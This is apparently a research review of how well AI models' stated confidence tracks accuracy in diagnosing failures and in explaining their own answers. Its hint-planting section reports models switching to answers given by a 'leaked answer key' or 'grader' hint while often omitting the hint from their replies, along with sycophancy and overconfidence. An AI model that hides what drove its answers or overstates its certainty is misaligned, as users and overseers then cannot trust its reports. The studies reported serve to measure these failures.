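GPT-6 Astra was right on 96% of the tasks with a definite answer, including tasks where the model should decline. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 69%, though safety refusals by Claude's provider lowered its score. There were only about 34 such tasks, each run three times, so the repeats give limited evidence of how consistently newer models answer. GPT-6 Astra was right in all three runs on 32 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in all three runs on 23 tasks, in some runs on seven, and in none on four. Comparing Gemini's answers across runs could flag the seven, but it might miss the four if the model made the same mistake each time.

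Recognizing when data can't settle a question is an important part of calibration, and GPT-6 Astra's result suggests that the best models can now do it well. Assigning the right probability to a claim is a separate skill. Leban and colleagues also ask models for ranges on some numerical answers, but the main score combines these ranges with the errors in single estimates, so it doesn't show how often the ranges contained the true value.

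No published study seems to have asked current frontier models to state their confidence in a large set of general causal claims. On general questions, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that two of 15 frontier models had better Brier scores than its human tester, while Michael and colleagues found that models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. Causal claims could follow either pattern.

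Researchers could detect some overconfidence without knowing which causal claims are true. *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility* (2026) checks whether a model's separate claims about the size of causal effects can all be true together. Scores varied widely between models and correlated strongly with general ability. The same approach would work for stated confidence. The probabilities of two incompatible claims can't add up to more than 100%, so a model that is 90% sure of each must be too confident in at least one.

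## How well does stated confidence track accuracy when an AI system diagnoses a particular event?

Researchers can retest a general causal claim on new data, but a particular failure happens once, and whoever diagnoses it has only the evidence that was recorded. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (Henry, Pradhan and Popovic, 2026) describes a recording of a device joining a Wi-Fi network. The device and the access point must exchange four messages before the connection works, and the recording stopped after the second. A human expert called the recording inconclusive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 concluded from the missing third message that the access point had rejected the device over a wrong password.

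How much a missing message counts depends on how complete the record is. Suppose two faults are equally likely. Fault A writes a certain error line 90% of the time and fault B writes it 10% of the time, and the line isn't in the log. If the log is complete, then

$$P(A) = \frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.90} = 10\%.$$

If the log keeps only half of all lines, the line would be missing 55% of the time under A and 95% of the time under B, so

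$$P(A) = \frac{0.55}{0.55 + 0.95} \approx 37\%.$$

A system that mistakes the partial log for a complete one will be 90% sure of fault B when it should be 63% sure. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (Henry, Pradhan and Choukir, 2026) proves more generally that, on average, the true cause loses support with each likely symptom that it produced but that is missing from the record.

An event can also have several real causes, some of which the AI system can't observe. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes an assistant that diagnoses failures in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. An engineer who used it described a failed job. The assistant correctly reported that the job couldn't download the software it needed. But an automatic clean-up rule on Amazon's cloud had deleted that software, and the assistant had no access to Amazon's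 records. The failed download and the clean-up rule both caused the failure, but an engineer would need to know about the rule to stop it happening again.

Engineers often learn the true cause only after fixing the problem, and even then they may disagree about whether an explanation captures it. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) tested a team of AI agents on 12 past incidents with Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Two experts who knew the eventual fix reviewed the agents' top three explanations for each incident. The first expert found an acceptable explanation in nine cases, and the second in four. If the system had stated 75% confidence for each incident that one of its three explanations was right, it would have been perfectly calibrated by the first expert's judgments but 42 points overconfident by the second's.

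### How often do models find the cause?

Most of the evidence comes from software failures with planted faults. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) reports 48,000 diagnoses by six open-weight models with 3 to 104 billion parameters. The failures came from two test systems, and each failure had a single known cause. The models received a list of alerts and a map of the dependencies between the system's parts, and had to give three ranked explanations. An explanation counted as right if it named both the faulty part and the type of fault.

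| | MicroSS | Online Boutique |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in the system | 24 | 60 |
| Types of fault | 5 | 15 |
| Best model, first explanation right | 31% | 3.5% |
| Best model, one of three right | 36% | 9% |
| Random guessing, first explanation right | 2% | 0.1% |

To find out why the models failed, the researchers had GPT-5 look for 16 kinds of reasoning mistake in 3,073 of the runs. Correct answers were at least 45% less likely when a model settled on one explanation too early, repeated itself without making progress, chose its evidence arbitrarily or kept a claim after the evidence contradicted it. These are associations, and hard cases may produce both the mistakes and the wrong answers.

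Oddly, relying on weak evidence was associated with better results. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the requirement to give three explanations. A model with good evidence for one explanation still had to add others, so a poorly supported guess often appeared alongside a correct answer. Confidence figures would have been useful here, since a model could have given the added guesses 5%, but the main results include no measure of confidence.

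The ARGUS assistant, which runs on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better on a much smaller test, naming the planted cause in all ten incidents. But *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examined 5,000 agent runs and found that agents which identified the faulty component often gave an incomplete account of how the fault had spread between services. An agent could reasonably be 95% sure of the component and much less sure of how the fault spread, so a single confidence figure for the whole explanation would be hard to interpret.

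Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CloudIR-Bench*, collected 950 incident reports published by Microsoft, Google, GitHub and Atlassian. They gave models a short summary of each incident, after removing any sentence that revealed the cause, and asked what the cause was. They manually checked 375 answers from GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Only 99 (26.4%) were right. Seven of those matched the official explanation precisely, and most of the others left out important details.

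Many of the wrong answers restated the symptom. In one incident, customers couldn't attach files to support requests because Google had changed the settings of a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. The model's explanation was that file uploading had failed, probably because of a problem with "the backend service, API, or database". Tran and colleagues note that official explanations often have the form "A due to B", where A is what people noticed and B is the cause. The models tended to repeat A, which was already in the summary, and get B wrong.

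The models declined to answer in only 16 of the 375 cases, which matters more for calibration than their low accuracy does. A few sentences about failed uploads are consistent with dozens of causes, and perhaps nobody could have identified the load balancer as the cause from them. A model that gave its best guess with 25% confidence would have been inaccurate but well calibrated.

The study also shows why a calibration test needs a proper check of correctness. GPT-4.1's explanations averaged between 80 and 82 out of 100 on the five collections of reports when scored with BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. When the researchers checked 125 GPT-4.1 explanations by hand, they accepted 34 (27%). Using text similarity as the measure of accuracy would wrongly make 80% confidence look about right.

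### Confidence against correctness

Most of this research measured accuracy but not calibration. Tran and colleagues used the models' confidence only to rank ten answers to the same question, and did not compare it with how often the answers were right. *SREGym* (2026), another test of AI agents on planted faults, includes ratings of high, medium and low confidence, which the grading model gives to its own grades rather than to the diagnoses. Seegers and colleagues avoided stated confidence because of its reputation for poor calibration, and instead ranked explanations partly by how many of their AI analysts had reached the same one.

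*PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), from Microsoft and the University of Illinois, was an early attempt to attach reliable confidence to root causes. It covered about 120,000 incidents from one company. GPT-4 found the right cause in 43.4% of the incidents and GPT-3.5 in less than a quarter. To decide which answers to trust, the researchers used a separate copy of GPT-4 in two steps, rather than asking the model that made the diagnosis. They gave this copy the incident, along with about 15 similar past incidents and their causes.

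This second model wrote several short analyses of whether the past incidents gave it enough evidence to judge the new one, and answered yes or no after each. The first score was the share of yes answers. The model then wrote several analyses of the proposed cause and rated the cause after each. The second score was the average rating. Finally, the researchers converted the two scores into a probability, using 2,000 incidents to find the conversion with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE).

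The resulting probabilities were well calibrated on new incidents. Asking whether there is enough evidence to judge seems to help. Without that question, calibration was much worse, because the second model overrated wrong causes and underrated right ones when it had little evidence. The conversion was also necessary, which means the model's raw ratings did not work as probabilities.

Low ECE is also a weak test of this method, because the conversion was designed to lower it, and assigning 43% confidence to every GPT-4 diagnosis would also keep it low. Experts were too expensive, so GPT-4 graded the diagnoses by comparing them with the official causes, with a cut-off set using human ratings. GPT-4 therefore proposed many of the causes, estimated the confidence and graded the answers, so some of the apparent calibration may come from errors common to all three roles.

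The Wi-Fi study is more recent, and it did ask the diagnosing model for its confidence. Henry and colleagues used 87 recordings from company networks, which made 104 cases because two experts had separately reviewed some of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated its confidence from 0 to 1, and in 74 of the 104 cases it gave exactly 0.95. Its rating hardly changed with the difficulty of the case, so it did little to show which diagnoses needed checking. On the same cases, Henry, Pradhan and Choukir found that accuracy did not rise steadily with stated confidence. They put overall accuracy at 77%, well below the 0.95 that the model gave most often.

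The study's main score is an imperfect test of this apparent overconfidence because it measures whether a diagnosis cites the same packets (the individual messages in a recording) as a reference answer, rather than directly checking whether the cause is right. Henry and colleagues left a direct check of the conclusions for later work. A model can cite the right packets and still misread them. In one recording, a device failed to look up a web address over an encrypted connection, then succeeded over an ordinary one. Sonnet 4.5 described both attempts accurately but concluded that the lookup had failed. Claude models also helped write the reference answers, which could make another Claude model's diagnoses look better than they are.

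No study seems to have measured how often a current frontier model's diagnoses are correct at each level of stated confidence, using a large set of failures whose true causes are known.

### A label based on evidence

A prototype of ARGUS asked the model for a confidence score. Senja and colleagues found that the scores were uncalibrated and changed when the model diagnosed the same incident again. They gave this as a reason for a design decision, not as an experimental result, but repeated runs can reveal unreliable scores even when the correct diagnosis is unknown. If the scores vary widely for the same incident and evidence, they can't all be good estimates.

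In ARGUS, a label replaced the confidence score. A fixed rule sets the label from the share of ARGUS's queries that succeeded and how many of three background sources supplied something useful. ARGUS queries monitoring systems for logs, measurements and the state of each program, and some queries fail, for instance because it lacks permission. The three background sources are a store of standard instructions for common alerts, a set of past incidents, and notes on particular subsystems.

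| Queries that succeeded | No background source | One source | Two or three sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Very Low | Low | Low |
| Some, but under 60% | Low | Medium | Medium |
| 60% or more, but not all | Medium | High | High |
| All | High | High | Very High |

The rule always gives the same label for the same investigation, and an engineer can see how the label was produced. But the label doesn't depend on what ARGUS concluded. If the model collected all the evidence and then identified the wrong program as the cause, the label would still be Very High. The rule also can't count queries that ARGUS has no way to make. In the case of the deleted software, ARGUS had no connection to Amazon's systems, so the most important gap in its evidence would not have lowered the label.

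Applying the rule to the published results of the ten test incidents gives seven a label of Very High and three a label of High. Graders fully accepted the stated cause in eight incidents and partly accepted it in two. Both partly accepted diagnoses were labelled Very High, and all three labelled High were fully accepted. If only full acceptance counts as right, the AUROC is 0.31, which is worse than guessing. With only two imperfect answers, this could easily be chance, but it does not support reading the label as the probability that a diagnosis is right.

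Of the six engineers whom Senja and colleagues interviewed, two found the confidence label useful, while three ignored it under pressure or thought it could do harm. One worried that a high-confidence label early in an incident would send the whole team in the wrong direction. According to the researchers, the engineers were sceptical because the label describes the quality of the evidence, and they wanted to know whether the diagnosis was correct.

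More evidence doesn't always produce a better diagnosis. When Riddell and colleagues withheld the alerts based on records of calls between services, accuracy often went up, apparently because those alerts were numerous and distracting. Henry, Pradhan and Choukir measured how closely the pieces of evidence cited in a diagnosis were connected to each other. This measure correlated with the quality of the diagnosis at up to 0.67, but the correlation disappeared once they controlled for the size of the recording, so a confidence label based on it would mostly have reflected that size.

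### Medical diagnosis

Medical studies have scored stated confidence too, though usually for naming a disease or answering an exam question. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested Claude and Gemini on four autoimmune diseases that cause blisters in the mouth. Claude had an ECE of 0.251 and Gemini 0.083, which makes Gemini look far better calibrated. But Claude had the better Brier score, at 0.0468 against 0.0558. (These Brier scores treat each disease as a separate yes/no question, so they are not comparable with the others in this report.)

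A model can have a high ECE and a low Brier score if it is usually right but underconfident. For example, a model that chose the right disease every time with 75% confidence would have an ECE of 0.25 but a low Brier score. Claude may therefore have been underconfident, which is safer in a doctor's assistant than overconfidence with the same ECE.

The model only had to name the disease, which in a sense explains the blisters because the disease causes them. It didn't have to identify what had triggered the disease in this patient or whether something else had contributed. It also chose from a list of four diseases that included the right one, whereas an engineer diagnosing a failed server has no such list and may never consider the actual cause.

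*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* is further from causal explanation, because it used 2,487 questions in the style of US medical exams. The Brier score for stated confidence, where lower is better, ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.42 for Phi-3-Mini, a much smaller model. Answering every question with 50% confidence would score 0.25, so Phi-3-Mini's stated confidence was worse than no information. Confidence taken from token probabilities scored better for every model, ranging from 0.09 to 0.35. All of these models are now old, and the result is little evidence of how well a current model's confidence would track its accuracy in explaining why a particular patient fell ill.

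### Stories with a majority answer

*Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2024) tested three models' stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, in explanations of particular events. The test used 187 short stories from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult questions for language models. Each story comes with a question, such as whether a character caused an outcome, and the answer key is what most people said.

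| Model | Agreement with the key | Share of answers with confidence of 95 or more | Agreement below 95 | Agreement at 95 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 71% | 78% | 71% | 72% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 68% | 86% | 56% | 71% |

GPT-4o's answers matched the key clearly more often when it was more confident, so its stated confidence was somewhat informative. GPT-4 Turbo's confidence told readers almost nothing about whether its answers matched. Mistral's match rate also differed with confidence, but this could be chance because it gave so few lower-confidence answers. All three models matched the key far less often than a confidence score of 95 implies. Because the key is based on majority judgment, they were overconfident about what most people would say, but not necessarily about the cause.

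Pawitan and Holmes also asked the models for fair betting odds that each answer was correct, but the models probably understood "odds" in different ways. GPT-4 Turbo gave even odds on 22% of the stories and lower odds on the rest. If these were odds in favour of its answers, it was never more than 50% sure, yet it had given a confidence of 95 or more on 78% of the same stories. It more likely used low odds to mean high confidence, as bookmakers do for a favourite. Mistral gave higher than even odds on nearly every story, so the same number could mean opposite things from the two models.

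## Do AI systems know the causes of their own answers, and how sure are they?

An assistant that blames the inventory service for an outage may add that it did so because of the refused connections in the log. An engineer can test this second claim without knowing what caused the outage, by deleting those lines and asking again in a new conversation. If the assistant now blames something else, the lines mattered, though they may have mattered even if it still blames inventory. In the cart-page outage, successful stock lookups had also dropped to zero, and either clue alone might have been enough to produce the same answer.

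*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines a self-explanation as faithful if it mentions a change to the prompt that altered the decision and omits one that didn't. In the paper's example, adding the word "secretly" to a story changes a model's judgement of Jordan from being generous to taking credit. A faithful explanation would cite that word, whether or not the judgement was correct.

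### What people can report

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. Shoppers chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but none gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people mostly explain their choices with common theories about why someone would make them. As evidence, they reported that outsiders who only read about an experiment tended to guess the same reasons the participants gave.

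In a 2005 study of choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The researchers then used sleight of hand to give people the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People missed about three quarters of the swaps. Many explained the choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to details that only the rejected face had.

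Critics replied that shoppers in the stockings experiment couldn't have observed the effect of position, because each saw only one arrangement and the effect shows up only across many shoppers. Some of those who denied it may therefore have been right about themselves. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts more reliably during a task than when they reconstruct their reasons later. Choice blindness shows that people can invent reasons, but it doesn't show that they always do, and *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) cites recent evidence that people can sometimes explain their decisions accurately.

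Nisbett and Wilson's comparison of people's explanations of their own behavior with outsiders' guesses matters most for language models. A speaker with no inside knowledge can still give a correct explanation by making the same guess a stranger would.

### A planted hint

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model first answered 498 multiple-choice exam questions without a hint. It then saw each question again with a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model had answered B before and now answered C, Young counted the hint as the cause. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then read the reasoning and judged whether the tested model had acknowledged relying on the hint.

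The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models were not clearly more likely to acknowledge the hint. The rate also depended heavily on the kind of hint.

| What the hint claimed | Answers that moved to the hinted option | Share acknowledging the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
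| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's data tags give this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| A leaked answer key gives this option | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The figure in the first row may make the models look worse than they are. Models sometimes change their answers when a question is repeated, even without a hint, and some of those changes will match the hinted option by chance. In those cases, an explanation that doesn't mention the hint is correct. Each row comes from 5,976 attempts. If 10% of answers would have changed on a repeat without a hint, and a third of those changes matched the hinted option, each row would include about 200 chance matches. That is nearly a third of the cases in the first row but only 6% of those in the last. Repeating the questions without hints would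 show how common these matches are.

The rates also depend on the judging method. A second method, which combined keyword searches with a panel of three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6% and raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 68.3% to 98.9%. Young warns that the hints were unusually explicit, which may have made models more likely to mention them.

Young's keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final replies. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. But the prompt asked them to select an answer, not to explain it, so leaving out the hint isn't a false explanation. Still, a user who sees only the reply will usually not find out about the hint.

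This test scores only the cases where the answer changed, so a model that always cited the hint as the cause, even when the hint made no difference, would get a perfect score. The hint is also visible in the prompt, so anyone who read the prompt could guess that a leaked answer key might affect the answer.

### Would the answer have changed?

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, asked models to predict their own answers. In one task, a model read a film's plot summary without seeing the poster, listed the film's genres, and said which genres it would list if it also had the poster. The researchers then gave the model both and compared the answers. They tested ten models that can read images, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on four tasks.

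The models predicted far fewer changes to their answers than occurred. In the film task, supplying the missing poster or summary changed a median of 70.1% of answers across models and conditions. The median rate of predicted changes was no higher than 9.6% in any task. Actual changes outnumbered predicted ones in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and condition, and no answers changed in the other two.

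The film task exaggerates the problem somewhat, because adding or dropping a single genre counts as a new answer. In a task about whether mathematical functions are odd or even, the median was only 7.4%. The prompt also included a sentence allowing models to repeat their answer if the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers removed that sentence for two models, the median rate of predicted changes in the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. Still, across all the alternative wordings, actual changes outnumbered predicted ones in 52 of 64 cases.

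Another version of the test has the model edit a text just enough to change its own verdict on it. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that larger models succeeded much more often. The model has to judge the edited text in a new conversation because, as *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) points out, its original verdict may bias it if still visible.

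### Inside knowledge or a good guess?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer similar questions, and reports that self-explanations do help. But a good guess about why the model gave its answer would help too. To find out whether a model has information about itself that outsiders lack, researchers have to compare its explanations with an outsider's.

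In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be odd or even. Training raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers then trained GPT-4o to predict the answers of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 70B, using as many examples as Llama had received about itself. Llama still predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, and its predictions were better calibrated.

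This is good evidence that a model can have an advantage in predicting itself, but little evidence that it knows the reasons for its answers. Llama may have worked out its answer internally and then checked whether the number was odd, without knowing why it chose that number. The advantage also didn't extend to long outputs such as stories, or to predicting sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. Sycophancy is the behaviour in this study most like being swayed by a planted hint.

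Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can report the reasons for their choices. They invented 100 characters, each with random preferences about one kind of purchase. "Macbeth", for example, might care a lot about ceiling height in a flat and slightly dislike natural light. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without stating the preferences. The models then made new choices as each character and, in separate conversations, reported how much weight they gave each feature.

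The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without the training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats can't explain the result. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The reports clearly contained some accurate information about the preferences the models were using. But a careful reader of Macbeth's 50 choices could also work out what he likes, and the models may have learned the same facts during training instead of observing their own decisions. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected.

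In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) also used planted hints but avoided the blind spot in scoring. They chose questions so that removing the hint changed the answer about half the time. A model had to predict whether its answer would change and what the new answer would be.

| Who predicted Qwen3-8B's answers | Fully correct predictions |
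|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without training | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on Qwen's behaviour | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on its own behaviour | 83.4% |

Without training, Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, much like the image models that predicted that a missing poster would make no difference. With training, it did far better than the outsider. In another experiment from the same paper, models learned to describe what patterns inside Llama 3.1 8B represent. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own patterns, but its close relative Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The advantage may therefore come from being built like the model being described, rather than from being that same model.

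The main evidence against privileged access also comes from comparing similar models. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared 21 open models' answers about sentences, such as which of two was grammatical, with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than a very similar model's answers did. These models weren't trained to predict themselves, so the result doesn't contradict the gains that Li and colleagues found. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) poses a broader challenge, finding that in the tests it examined, a simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the model reporting on itself.

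*Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers some evidence that training a model to explain itself improves its introspection. Such training can slightly change how the model behaves, and the paper reports that the explanations followed the new behaviour even though the training examples described the old one. This result is hard to explain by memorization of the examples. Overall, models without such training are often bad at identifying what influences their answers, and training can make them much better, but researchers still disagree about whether the improvement comes from introspection.

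### A fluent diagnosis of a wrong answer

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to their writers, a 17-year-old boy, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The boy's answer was formal and hedged, while the 45-year-old wrote about hockey tickets. Each model guessed and stated its confidence, then learned who had written what and explained its guesses.

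| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

The first two columns cover sessions with no added context, and the last also includes two other versions of the prompt. Random guessing would get a third of the matches right. DeepSeek V4 showed the bias most strongly, giving the boy's answer to an adult in 90% of the sessions with no added context. It also wrote about stereotyping more than any other model.

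Lee concludes that such explanations are better seen as plausible writing than as a record of how the model made its judgments. In support of this, DeepSeek and GPT-4o were about equally inaccurate, but one mentioned stereotypes 34 times as often as the other, which looks more like a difference in style than in self-knowledge. Even so, DeepSeek's diagnosis may well have been true, since a model can be right about why it failed and still fail again. This is particularly so here because each session started afresh, and the model couldn't use what it had written earlier. Claude Fable 5 also had far fewer mistakes to explain.

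The study didn't test the diagnosis, and three texts are too few to show how common the bias is. Someone could test the diagnosis by rewriting the boy's answer in casual language, without changing its content, and seeing whether DeepSeek then attributes it to the 17-year-old. The confidence figures don't show whether the diagnosis is right either, because they refer to the guesses, not the explanations.

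### How sure are models of their self-explanations?

Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) made an early attempt to measure how sure language models are of their own explanations, in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4 and two older models to solve problems, explain their answers and state their confidence in the explanations. Stated confidence averaged 94.46% and varied too little to show which explanations to trust.

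One of the paper's examples is a problem about two boys that requires adding 11 and 17 peaches. The model's explanation gives 60% of the importance to the word "peaches", 20% to each boy's name and none to either number, with 100% confidence. The explanation is plainly wrong, since the sum would still be 28 with apples instead of peaches but would change if 17 became 18. But the 100% may be the model's confidence in its answer rather than in the explanation. The prompt has the model give its "final answer and overall confidence" on one line, and only a note underneath specifies that the confidence is about the importance scores. For step-by-step explanations, the prompt has the model rate how sure it is that its reasoning is correct, not whether that reasoning produced the answer.

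Tanneru and colleagues also measured agreement-based confidence by rewording each question and checking whether the explanation stayed the same. Explanations that stayed the same tended to be more faithful, but this result is tentative because it comes from averages for only five sets of questions. For explanations that ranked words, they tested faithfulness by replacing important words with synonyms and checking whether the new explanation used the synonyms. They did not check whether the answer depended on those words.

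*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) comes closer because it scores models' confidence in their self-reports against real interventions. Ferrara altered the internal calculations of eight open-weight models as they ran, or only pretended to, and asked each model whether anything had changed and how sure it was. The models' yes/no answers were no better than guesses, with an AUROC of about 0.5007.

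In all 190 scored trials, the model Qwen2.5-7B answered that nothing had changed, which was true in 96 of them. Its confidence averaged 86% in those trials and 62% in the other 94. Overall, its confidence averaged about 74% and its accuracy was 51%, so it was overconfident by about 23 points. Still, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.647. This may not be self-knowledge, since disturbing a model's calculations could lower the confidence it reports without the model detecting the disturbance. The AUROC was also the best of eight results.

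Larger models may do better at noticing interference. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) planted concepts inside two models, the larger with 235 billion parameters. With some prompts, both detected a moderate share of the planted concepts and raised no false alarms. But a model that is well calibrated about whether it was altered might not be well calibrated about why it gave a particular answer.

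Explanations can also make people surer than they should be. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

No published study seems to have asked models how sure they are of what caused their answers and then scored their stated confidence by changing the supposed causes. We therefore know something about the accuracy of self-explanations and very little about their calibration.

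### The missing experiment

The experiment could use questions that each contain several clues, such as log entries or hints, including some that should be irrelevant. After the model answers, the experimenter asks it a question with only one reasonable meaning: "If someone asked you this again without the line about refused connections, how likely is it that you would give a different answer?" The order matters because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns, asking for an explanation can change the decision.

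The same paper points out that a model's answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same, so one repeat isn't enough. The researchers should run each question about ten times without the line and ten times with it, each in a new conversation. Suppose the model gives a cause other than inventory in seven of the ten runs without the line and one of the ten runs with it. A stated chance of 70% would then be about right, and the line would account for 60 of those 70 percentage points. If the answer changed in seven of ten runs both with and without the line, 70% would still be a good forecast, but the line would have had no effect. So the model should also forecast how often its answer would change if the line stayed in. The difference between the two forecasts is its estimate of how much the line matters.

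Researchers could grade the forecasts with the Brier score, which is best when the model's stated probability matches the share of repeats in which its answer changes. They could also remove irrelevant lines to catch a model that claims every clue was decisive, and remove clues in pairs to catch cases like the cart-page outage, where either of two clues may be enough on its own.

Other models, including one closely related to the model being tested, should also make these forecasts after reading the same question and answer. If they score just as well, the tested model's confidence could be perfectly calibrated and still rest on the kind of guess that Nisbett and Wilson's outside observers made. If the tested model scores higher than even the closely related one, that would be evidence that it has inside knowledge of what caused its answer.

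With 1,000 different questions and forecasts spread evenly over five levels of confidence, each level would have 200 forecasts. At the 80% level, chance alone would move the result by up to about six points either way. The repeats would take 20,000 runs, about half as many as Young used to test 12 models on planted hints.

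## Where does a model's stated confidence come from?

When an assistant says it is 90% sure of a diagnosis, that figure may come from an internal estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. The model may instead be imitating how people write. People who explain an outage online mostly sound sure, so a model trained on their text may sound sure whether or not it is right.

If a model's stated confidence reflects an internal estimate, researchers should be able to find that estimate, change it, and see the stated confidence change too. The estimate should also affect other behaviour, such as whether the model declines to answer, and it shouldn't depend on how someone words the request or who gave the answer. If the stated confidence is an imitation, it should stay high on both easy and hard questions and shift with the surrounding text.

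In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), five models stated confidence mostly above 90% on 10,000 reasoning problems, although their accuracy varied considerably. This could happen if models imitate how confidently people express themselves, but it could also happen if their internal estimates are always too high. A model could also have a rough internal estimate and express it in the confident way people do.

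### Changing confidence from the inside

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) examines when models decline to answer. The study had four phases and used 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

In the first phase, the models had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded each model's token-probability confidence and separately had the model rate its answer with one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In the second phase, the models could also decline to answer. GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, mostly those on which its token-probability confidence had been low. It was equally likely to answer or decline when that confidence was about 77%.

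The third phase tested whether confidence causes this behaviour. It used Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose internal activity researchers can read and change. At each layer of the model, that activity is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged the lists from 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred an answer to declining ($H$), and subtracted the average from 25 questions on which the preference was weak ($L$). They then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activity $r$ on 500 new questions:

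$$v = \bar{r}_H - \bar{r}_L, \qquad r_{\text{new}} = r + \alpha v.$$

This technique is called steering. With the strongest push towards low confidence, Gemma declined 66.5% of the questions. With the strongest push towards high confidence, it declined 7.0%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered was 53.7% instead of 59.2%.

In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to decline to answer if their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. It declined half the time when its confidence was 80% and the threshold was only 46%. The original instruction had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that worked best.

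The steering result is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers built the direction $v$ from the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so moving probability from declining to answering reduces declining almost by definition. The experiment also changed token-probability confidence, not stated confidence.

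The evidence on stated confidence is correlational. In all four models tested, stated confidence helped predict whether the model would later decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for token probability and question difficulty. But it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### When does the number form?

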